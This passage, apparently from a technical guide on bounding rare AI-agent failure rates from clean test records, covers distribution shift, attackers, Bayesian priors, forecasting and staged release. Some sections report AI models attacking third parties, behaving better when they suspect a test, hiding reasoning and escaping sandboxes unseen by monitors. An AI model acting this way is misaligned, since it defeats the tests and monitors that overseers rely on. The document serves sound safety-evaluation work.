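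One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the most serious case even if it had been running. The model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated this claim as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and gave the monitor only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Extra material can therefore make a judge miss faults, as missing material did for Mohammadi's judge, so a team should measure sensitivity on exactly the material its judge will receive.

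A limit on the number of actions could have hidden another incident. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target before it found a real company with a similar name and attacked that instead. A test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have recorded no failure.

Anthropic's tests before release hadn't provoked this behaviour either. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. The company has since built simulations with both features. In one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs.

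Another simulation recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. As a positive control, Anthropic used a model it had trained to cheat on its tasks, which carried out the attack in 38% of runs. If an acceptable model would never do so, a clean run provides about 0.7 bits of evidence. Eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, had clean records. The control showed that the simulation could provoke an attack from a model with one particular flaw, but Mythos 5 was unsafe in a way that the simulation didn't reveal.

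## Carrying the result from the test to deployment

Suppose the folder-tidying team has run 1,000 independent trials, its scoring catches every wrong deletion, and it found none. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.30%, but this applies only to tasks sampled the same way as the test tasks, and staff may send different ones.

As Kaur's example of an untested kind of request showed, the record puts no upper limit on the failure rate in another population unless some assumption links that population to the one tested. Running more trials from the test population wouldn't change that.

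### Limiting how much the mix of tasks changes

One assumption that works is a limit on how much more common any kind of task becomes. Let $t_k$ be the share of tasks of kind $k$ in the test population, $d_k$ their share in deployment, and $f_k$ the agent's failure rate on them. If no kind is more than $M$ times as common in deployment as in the test, then $d_k \le M t_k$ for every kind, and

$$\sum_k d_k f_k \;\le\; M\sum_k t_k f_k \;\le\; \frac{3M}{n}$$

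The left sum is the failure rate in deployment. The middle sum is the failure rate in the test population, which the clean record bounds at $3/n$.

With $M = 10$ and 1,000 clean trials, the bound for deployment is 3%. An agent's failure rate can be that high. Suppose requests about shared drives make up 1% of the test population but 10% of what staff send, and the agent deletes a wrong file on 30% of these requests and never on any others. Its failure rate in the test population is 0.3%, so it has a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 trials without a failure. In deployment its failure rate is 3%. At 1,000 requests a month, that means 30 wrong deletions, compared with three at the test rate.

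With the same mix of tasks, it would take 10,000 clean trials to bring the bound for deployment down to 0.3%. But a team that knows which kind it has under-tested needs far fewer. If it has run $n_k$ clean trials of each kind, the chance of that record is at most $e^{-\sum n_k f_k}$, so the bound on the deployment rate is

$$3 \times \max_k \frac{d_k}{n_k}$$

The original 1,000 trials included about ten on shared drives, which gives an upper bound of $3 \times 0.10/10$, or 3%. Another 90 trials on shared drives without a failure would lower the bound to 0.3%.

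If the test left out some kind of task altogether, no value of $M$ is large enough. Suppose 2% of deployed requests involve cloud backups and the test had none. The agent might fail on every one of them, so the team has to add 2% to the 3% it calculated for everything else. In general, if untested kinds of task make up a share $u$ of deployment, the bound is $u + 3M/n$, and running more tasks of the kinds already tested can't bring it below $u$.

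The team can estimate $u$ from a log of real requests. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula, is the share of logged requests whose kind appears only once. If 20 of 1,000 requests meet that condition, about 2% of future requests will be of a kind that isn't in the log. Testing every kind in the log would therefore still leave $u$ at around 2%.

The derivation assumes that $f_k$ is the same in the test and in deployment, so its validity depends on how the team divides tasks into kinds. Broad kinds make $M$ look small, but the deployed tasks of a kind may be riskier than the tested ones. If the kinds are very narrow, most deployed tasks will belong to a kind that the team never tested.

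### Small changes in wording

The rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how narrow the categories may need to be. On the request about xenophobic attitudes, the worst of 25 harmless rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Phi-4's chance rose from about 1 in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

Estimates as small as 1 in 8 million are uncertain, so it helps that Angell and colleagues also checked the effect by plain sampling. For 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate:

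| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | With the worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A typical rewording would change the failure rate less than the worst of 25. But a small share of bad wordings can account for most of the average failure rate. If one in 1,000 people who asked Llama-3.1-8B the xenophobia question used the worst wording, those people alone would bring the overall failure rate to 0.028%, about 2,000 times the rate for the original wording.

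Someone sorting tasks by subject would put all 25 versions in the same category and conclude that $M = 1$. It's safer to take test tasks from real requests, exactly as people typed them, than to write one tidy version of each.

Published benchmarks are not much like real requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity was based on shared words, and the other used a neural network to compare meanings. On the first measure, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to real queries. On the second, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. By two other measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

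We can't convert these scores into a value of $M$ or use them to determine which population has the higher failure rate. Most everyday questions are harmless, so a chatbot probably gives fewer harmful answers to them than to AdvBench. Kaur also notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents only ordinary use. A benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary requests and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle whether it does, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

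### People who look for failures

The argument with $M$ assumes that users send tasks without regard to whether the agent will fail, but an attacker chooses requests that make it fail. Such a request could make up one in a million of the test population and still be the only one an attacker uses. The failure rate for attackers could therefore be close to 100% even if the average failure rate over the test population is tiny.

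A clean record on 1,000 random tasks is compatible with 0.3% of the tasks in the population causing a failure every time. If the share were that high, an attacker who sent 1,000 random tasks from the same population would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that causes a failure. An attacker who learns from each response would usually need fewer. The attacker can then repeat the task or publish it, so one discovery may lead to thousands of failures.

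*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a filter that let through 0.0% of a fixed set of attacks but 8.2% of generated ones. Anyone making a claim about attackers should therefore base it on whole campaigns, as in the earlier discussion of red-teaming, and state the skill, access and budget of the people who ran them. Fifty-nine unsuccessful campaigns of one afternoon each would be weak evidence about what an attacker could do in a month.

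### Models that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently in a test than in deployment, even on the same task, because something about the test reveals that it is a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

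This proves only that the possibility came up in the model's reasoning, not that the model behaved better as a result or that it would behave badly in deployment. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In the incident with the malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and went ahead with the attack.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures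 on how often models do this in ordinary use.

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a tester can run the same task with and without a clue that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does this with a task that tempts a model to cheat. When one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

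This work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison covers only one environment and a very blunt clue. But Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of the environments peralice had built to catch cheating, and it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. We would expect this if the model recognised the tests, though an ordinary task might also just offer different incentives to cheat.

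If a team's test contained a clue like this that was absent in deployment, and the clue reduced the failure rate on every task by the same factor, the team would need to multiply its upper bound by about five. With 1,000 clean trials and $M = 1$, the bound would rise from 0.30% to about 1.5%. But the team can't assume that the factor is the same for other tasks or models.

A more cautious calculation uses only the trials in which the model showed no suspicion. If it voiced suspicion in 96% of 1,000 trials, 40 remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate from those is 7.2%. This bound is still too low if the model sometimes suspected a test without writing it down. The tasks in these 40 trials may also be unusual, since something about them made the model less suspicious.

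### Changes to the agent

A clean record applies to the particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that was tested. The two versions of Fable show how much a model update can matter. Four days before publishing the result for Fable 5.2, peralice wrote that models often don't stop cheating when it is obvious that they are being tested. A team that had checked Fable 5.1 and decided that clues about being tested made little difference would have been wrong about Fable 5.2. After an update, a team needs to repeat both the test and its checks on the test.

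Giving an agent new tools can create new ways for it to fail. If the folder-tidying agent receives access to email after the test, the team has no trials in which the agent could have sent an unauthorised message. The upper bound on the rate of that failure is therefore 100%, whatever the test results on deletions. Email access could also affect deletions, for instance if the agent starts acting on messages that ask it to remove files.

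Wider permissions have a similar effect. An agent that could reach only one employee's folders during the test may have tried to delete files elsewhere and received an error. If the team counted those runs as clean because no file disappeared, it would have missed behaviour that could delete files once the agent has access to the whole company's folders. Counting attempted deletions as failures would reveal this before deployment.

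Some changes preserve the bound. Suppose the team adds a check that ends the run whenever it blocks a deletion, and nothing else changes. Every wrong deletion that still happens would also have happened before, so the failure rate can't have risen. This argument fails if the agent can continue after a block, because the agent might then try something else, such as overwriting the file.

The safe choice after most other changes is to start a new count, as it is after a fix. The team should record the exact model version and settings for every trial and, if it can, stop its provider from switching versions automatically.

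### Forecasting from a small test to heavy use

Even if the tasks and the agent stay the same, deployment may involve thousands of times as many requests as the test. The agent may also have come much closer to failing on some test tasks than on others, which a count of zero failures doesn't show. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to predict how likely a model is to fail on the worst request in a much larger set.

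They start with a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If $p$ is this probability, the method gives the request a score of

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as $p$ does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of requests above a score falls along a straight line:

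$$\ln(\text{share of requests scoring above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. The forecast for the worst of $n$ requests is the score that, on the extended line, one request in $n$ exceeds.

Suppose a test has 1,000 requests. The worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$), and the tenth worst has 1 in a million ($10^{-6}$). If we draw the line through just these two points for simplicity, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 requests and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. Sampling one answer to each of the original 1,000 requests would almost certainly have shown no failures.

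To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, then compared the forecast with the true value. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

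The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. That is good for a forecast, but a 95% upper bound can be too low at most 5% of the time, so a safety claim shouldn't treat the forecast as a 95% upper bound.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which can be computed directly from the model. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would have an elicitation probability above 50%. They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, while varying the instructions that set up the model as an assistant. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what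 it does as an agent.

For an agent, no single sentence's probability can represent the probability of a wrong deletion, so the team would have to run each task many times. At 50 cents a run, 100 runs of each of 1,000 tasks would cost $50,000. If no run produced a wrong deletion, every estimated probability would be zero and the team would have nothing to fit a line to. Jones and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When fewer than ten requests for a substance had produced a harmful answer in 100 samples, they increased the number of samples to 500.

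The forecasts also assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, so they account for the amount of use but not for changes in the tasks. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt. An alternative is to search directly for the worst request, but they point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong requests.

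Angell and colleagues replace the specific sentence with an estimate of the chance of any harmful answer. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test requests with a probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of test requests exceed $\tau$, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will.

The researchers split the 7,725 rewordings at random, used 30% to make predictions and compared these with the results from the other 70%. The predictions were close at several values of $\tau$. However, each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request would have had some in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting them for new requests.

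Angell and colleagues take $F$ directly from the test results instead of fitting a curve to the tail, which avoids assuming the tail's shape. But if no test request exceeds $\tau$, the formula predicts that no deployed request will. With about 2,300 test requests, by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of requests could still exceed it. They studied single questions to models that don't reason before answering. They describe but haven't tested a way to extend the probability estimates to longer conversations, which would require a model of how users respond.

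### Releasing the agent in stages

The most direct way to get trials from the deployment population is to deploy the agent to a few users and monitor it. A team might begin with 20 employees and require a person to approve every deletion. If the team counts each wrong deletion the agent proposes as a failure, it can estimate the failure rate on real requests before letting the agent delete files without approval.

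Pilot trials can count for much more than test trials. Suppose the agent has completed $n_t$ clean test trials, with a factor of $M$ between test and deployment, and $n_p$ clean trials on real requests. If its failure rate in deployment is $p$, its rate in the test population is at least $p/M$. The chance of both clean records is at most $e^{-p(n_t/M + n_p)}$, and the combined upper bound is

$$\frac{3}{n_t/M + n_p}$$

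With $M = 10$, the 1,000 test trials provide as much evidence as 100 real requests. Adding 100 failure-free requests from the pilot would lower the upper bound from 3% to 1.5%, and adding 1,000 would lower it to 0.27%.

This works only if failures during the pilot are detected. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models through several layers, including probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the agent did, automated investigation and a human response. The company tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which serve as positive controls.

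AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that people don't yet understand their limits well. In one of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

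If a pilot's monitor missed 45% of wrong deletions, 1,000 requests with no detected failures would count as only 550, and the combined bound would be 0.46% instead of 0.27%. Human reviewers can also miss wrong deletions, and they may miss more as they get used to clicking "approve".

Pilot users may also differ from later ones. Volunteers tend to be more careful or more technical, attackers may ignore a product that has 20 users, and people find new uses for an agent as they get to know it. Jones and colleagues note that a beta test can partly correct for differences between test and deployment, but not for changes over time. They suggest continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release and using the forecast to judge how much longer the system can run at low risk.

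Before each expansion, the team should estimate $M$ again for the next group of users. Statistical rules exist for how far a pilot with no observed failures justifies extending use, but they can't correct for users the pilot didn't represent. If the next stage also removes the approval step or gives the agent more access, the team should make that change for a few users first, so it has some trials of the new arrangement before everyone depends on it.

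## Combining a clean record with what was already known

Suppose two teams each test an agent 100 times and see no failures. The first agent is completely new. The second had tidied folders for a year without a wrong deletion before one of its instructions was reworded for this test. Both get an upper bound of 2.95% on their failure rate, because the formula uses only the trials, but most people would have more confidence in the second agent.

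Bayesian statistics can take such knowledge into account. The team states a *prior*, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the trial results to get a *posterior*. The posterior gives the probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below some number, which a confidence level can't do.

### Updating a beta prior

The usual prior for a failure rate $p$ is a beta distribution, the family of curves that described differences between tasks earlier. Its density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. The chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution with $b+n$ in place of $b$, so the chance of a failure on the next trial is

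$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

The *uniform prior* has $a = b = 1$ and treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After $n$ clean trials, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, and the chance of a failure on the next trial is $1/(n+2)$, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. The *Jeffreys prior* has $a = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which puts more weight near 0% and 100%. It gives a 95% upper limit of about $1.9/n$ and a chance of failure on the next trial of $1/(2n+2)$.

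People use both priors to express a lack of information, but the two priors give different results. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that among the common choices, only the uniform prior and one named after Zellner agree with the rule of three. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior for small evaluations of language models. Winkler and colleagues see the disagreement as a reason to use a prior that contains real information.

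The table shows how much the choice matters after 100 clean trials:

| Prior | 95% limit on the failure rate | Chance of failure on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents failed about 5% of the time ($a=5$, $b=95$) | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Uniform | 2.9% | 0.98% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9% | 0.50% |
| Uniform, then 900 earlier clean trials | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 10% on exactly zero, the rest uniform | 0.49% | 0.08% |
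| 50% on exactly zero, the rest uniform | 0% | 0.01% |

The choice of prior still matters after a long clean record, whereas in most statistical problems enough data makes it unimportant. After 10,000 clean trials, the uniform prior gives a limit of 0.030%, about 1.6 times the 0.019% that the Jeffreys prior gives.

Tuyl and colleagues also correct the common mistake of using the rule of three to treat three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives about a 6% chance of four or more failures in the next 1,000.

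### Putting some weight on exactly zero

A beta prior gives the single value $p = 0$ no probability, so no number of clean trials can make it believable that the agent never fails. According to Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, the statistician Harold Jeffreys noticed more than 100 years ago that a prior might need some weight on exactly zero. If that weight is $w$ and the rest of the prior is uniform, the probability of zero after $n$ clean trials is

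$$\frac{w(n+1)}{w(n+1)+1-w}$$

With $w = 50\%$, 100 clean trials raise the probability of a zero failure rate to 99%. That is far too much confidence from so few trials, and *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) explains why. The uniform part of the prior assumes that if the system can fail, it fails half the time on average. A few clean trials are enough to refute this seemingly pessimistic assumption, which shifts the probability toward a zero failure rate. If the team instead thinks the agent is equally likely to never fail or to fail once in 1,000 runs, the same 100 trials raise the probability of a zero failure rate from 50% to only 52.5%.

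Engineers disagree about whether it is justified to give any probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes a "statistical" camp that wants failure rates from realistic tests and a "perfectionist" camp that wants evidence that a program has no defects. The statistical camp generally assumes that the chance of a program having no defects is zero, which is about right for most software.

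The main argument for the perfectionist camp is that a small failure rate can still leave a substantial chance of failure over a long period. Bertolino and Strigini consider a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights. If a system fails on one flight in 10 million, it has only a 70% chance of getting through all of them without failing. If there is a 90% probability that the system has no dangerous defects, its chance of never failing is at least 90%, however many flights there are.

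However, nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, and developers' confidence has sometimes been badly wrong. The first Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 had a defect that was certain to destroy the rocket. Bertolino and Strigini think a probability of perfection above 90% is plausible only for a very simple, heavily checked program, or when perfection means only the absence of one specific kind of failure that a proof or rigorous check rules out.

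By that standard, a team shouldn't put much weight on the possibility that a language model's own failure rate is exactly zero. The model samples its outputs at random, which usually leaves some chance of an unwanted action, as Angell and colleagues' 10,000 samples per request suggest. A failure rate of zero is much more plausible for a small program that refuses every deletion outside one folder.

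### Taking the worst prior that fits

A team can rarely justify a whole prior distribution. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but experts on critical software almost never learn a product's true failure rate. Reliability engineers therefore developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only a partial belief from the assessor. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among those that fit this belief.

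Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. They consider the claim that the cars have at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers. The developers aimed for a rate 100 times lower. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that they achieved it, and has no view about how the other 10% of the probability is distributed.

After a test without deaths, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the developers' target, because any lower rate would make a clean record more likely. It puts the other 10% just above the rate in the claim, where the cars are unacceptable but most likely to pass. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, $\epsilon$ the target and $p$ the rate in the claim. After $n$ miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are at least

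$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{n(p-\epsilon)}$$

A 95% probability corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The odds start at 9 to 1, so the exponential has to reach 19/9, or 2.11, which takes 69 million miles when $p-\epsilon$ is $1.08 \times 10^{-8}$. If the assessor is 10% confident at the start, the odds start at 1 to 9, the exponential has to reach 171, and the cars need 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure, which uses no prior, was 275 million.

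The same formula works for an agent. Suppose a team wants a 95% probability that its agent fails in at most 1 in 1,000 runs, and has some prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

The bottom row shows the danger of relying on initial confidence. A team that starts with 95% confidence needs no test. A team that starts with 90% needs only a short one, which an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 47% chance of passing, compared with 5% for the usual 2,995 trials. If the team's initial confidence was unjustified, the test offers little protection.

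Much of the confidence can also come from details of the prior that nobody has thought about. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start from a uniform prior, under which 4,602 clean runs give a 99% chance that the next 46 are also clean. They then keep only what the uniform prior implies about three broad ranges of failure rate, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and take the worst prior that fits. With that prior, the same claim requires 46,861 clean runs, about ten times as many.

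Winkler and colleagues argue that it is better to state what one actually believes than to err toward caution, because cautious inputs can lead to risky decisions, as with the newborn's screening test. Conservative Bayesian inference mostly avoids this problem because it finds the worst case for the final claim, instead of feeding a cautious number into a further calculation. But the worst-case prior differs from claim to claim. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior chosen to give the lowest probability of operating without failure in future may give too optimistic a result for any other claim, such as the probability that the system never fails.

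### Extending a pilot step by step

A team can use the same approach to decide how far to expand a pilot. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask the assessor only for the probability that the failure rate is zero. They then calculate a *confidence horizon*, the amount of further use that will be free of failures with a chosen probability, even under the worst prior. The horizon is a fixed multiple of the clean use so far.

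| Prior probability that the failure rate is zero | Horizon at 95% after 1,000 clean requests |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |

With a prior probability of 92%, a company could run 1,000 requests, then 5,000 more, then 30,000 more, as long as it sees no failures. If use is growing, the horizon is shorter in calendar time. Bishop and colleagues calculate that it is about 1.45 times the period so far for a vehicle fleet growing at a constant rate, compared with five times for a fleet of constant size. After five years, the growing fleet's horizon is 7.2 years, and it drops to 5.8 if the manufacturer suddenly doubles production.

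For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues replace a failure rate of zero with one so low that it hardly matters over the period in question. In one example, a developer is 80% confident that its self-driving car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accidents during early tests. It can then plan about three times as much further driving as it has already completed without an accident. The developer can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there are no accidents, it then has 13 car-months of driving, which supports 39 more, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

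Most of the confidence still comes from the prior. If there is a 92% probability that the failure rate is zero, the chance of never seeing a failure is at least 92% before the pilot begins, and the pilot only has to raise it to 95%. An assessor who starts at 50% and sees 1,000 clean requests can be 95% confident only that the next 200 will also be clean.

A single failure removes all confidence, because it shows that the failure rate isn't zero, and the worst prior then allows almost any rate. Bishop and colleagues consider this a reasonable alarm early in a product's life. But a company with millions of users will eventually see a failure even from an acceptable agent, and the method provides no way to decide what to do then. It also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes.

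### Weighing a clean record against one failure

Kaur avoids a full prior by comparing just two failure rates, one unacceptable and one acceptable. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under the first divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is

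$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} = 0.77$$

which is almost no evidence. If the odds were even before the test, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 44%.

When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, a failure is twice as likely from an unsafe model. One failure in 520 prompts therefore roughly doubles the ratio, to 1.54. The table starts from even odds each time:

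| Unacceptable and acceptable rates | Probability of unsafe after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 750 and 1 in 1,500 | 41% | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

If the unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, the clean record moves the probability further from 50% than one failure does, so Kaur describes it as the stronger evidence. But both results favour the safer rate. An unsafe model would average 5.2 failures in 520 prompts and an acceptable one 2.6, so one failure is fewer than we would expect from either. When failures are rarer, both models are likely to produce a clean record, while one failure points towards the unsafe model.

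A clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate $p$ is about $0.69/n$. A clean record multiplies the odds by about $e^{-np/2}$ and one failure multiplies them by about $2e^{-np/2}$, so when $np = \ln 2$, or about 0.69, the clean record lowers the odds by the same factor that the failure raises them. This rate is about 1 in 750 for 520 prompts and 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts, so a longer clean record is strong evidence about rarer failures. At twice this rate, one failure doesn't change the odds.

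This comparison applies only to the two chosen rates. If the acceptable model is one that never fails, a single confirmed failure rules it out, regardless of what the clean record would have shown.

How small the ratio must be depends on the costs of error and the odds before the test. If deploying an unsafe model is $L$ times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are $O_0$, Kaur's rule is to deploy when the ratio is at most

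$$\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

The earlier figure of 9,204 clean prompts, for rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, assumes $L = 100$ and even odds that the model is unsafe. If the model had a 10% chance of being unsafe to begin with, the developer would need 4,813 clean prompts, and if it had a 90% chance, 13,595. At these rates, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77, which changes the decision only if $L\,O_0$ is between 1 and 1.3, so they make no difference for almost any developer.

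### Evidence that isn't a trial

Laplace applied the rule of succession to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands why it rises. Similarly, knowing how a system works can justify more confidence than trials alone do.

Enforced permissions are often the best such evidence for an agent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies systems in which a complex component is backed up by one so simple that it may be perfect. For such systems, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) multiplies the complex component's failure rate by the probability that the simple one is imperfect to get a conservative bound on the probability of failure.

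Suppose an agent attempts a wrong deletion in at most 1 in 1,000 runs, and there is a 1% chance that the program that checks its permissions has any flaw. The chance of a wrong deletion on a given request is then at most 1 in 100,000, even if a flawed program would let every wrong deletion through. The team needs 2,995 clean trials to support the 1-in-1,000 figure, whereas testing the whole system to 1 in 100,000 would take 299,572.

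That figure averages over a 99% chance that no wrong deletion ever gets through and a 1% chance that up to 1 in 1,000 requests goes wrong. The team also needs to justify the 1%. An engineer might do that by inspecting a short program that blocks deletions outside one folder, but could hardly do it by inspecting a second language model that reviews the first. For such a reviewer, the team needs a measured miss rate instead.

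Design arguments and proofs cover only what they describe. Bertolino and Strigini object to treating a proof of correctness as certainty, because a proof concerns the written specification, which may differ from what users need. They recommend realistic tests even when there is a strong argument that the software is perfect; a single such test would have revealed Ariane 5's defect.

Teams can easily collect evidence from an agent's earlier versions, but they can also easily overrate it. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether an update has made an agent worse, lets a team put the agent's history, such as a usual pass rate of 92%, into a beta prior. If the team can show that an update didn't make the agent less safe, it can count the old version's clean trials as if they were the new version's, and any error will be on the cautious side. Bishop and colleagues set the same condition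 for cars. That condition is hard to meet for a new language model, as the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 showed.

A team could also argue from how often its past versions have been safe. Under a uniform prior, the rule of succession gives a 90% chance that the next version is safe after eight safe ones in a row. But the team can't be sure that all eight were safe, since their records may also have been too short to show rare failures. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such versions as having a very low failure rate, not a rate of zero.

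The prior should also include failures in earlier versions. Salako and Muhammad cite a result by Littlewood and Wright that restarting the count after a fix is less conservative than keeping the old record, including the failure, and assuming the fix changed nothing. In their example, a system with no failures needs 4,602 runs, and one with a single failure needs 9,229 in total. If the failure came on run 1,000, restarting would require 4,602 more runs, while keeping the record would require 8,229.

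A team can also count the same evidence twice. If developers are 90% confident because the agent did well in internal tests, those tests are already in the prior, and adding them to $n$ would overstate the evidence. Raising the prior confidence from 50% to 90% also cuts the number of trials required from 2,973 to 755, so a team that picks its prior after seeing the results can choose one that fits the claim it wants to make. The team should write down the prior and the reasons for it before the first trial, and preferably have someone with no stake in the release date set it.

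## Estimating very small failure rates by importance sampling

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by plain testing takes 299,572 trials without a failure. A prior can reduce that number, but only by relying on what the team already believes. *Importance sampling* is meant to get more information from each trial instead. The team tests an altered version of the agent, called the *proposal*, that fails much more often, then corrects for the alteration to estimate how often the original agent fails.

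### Weighting each failure

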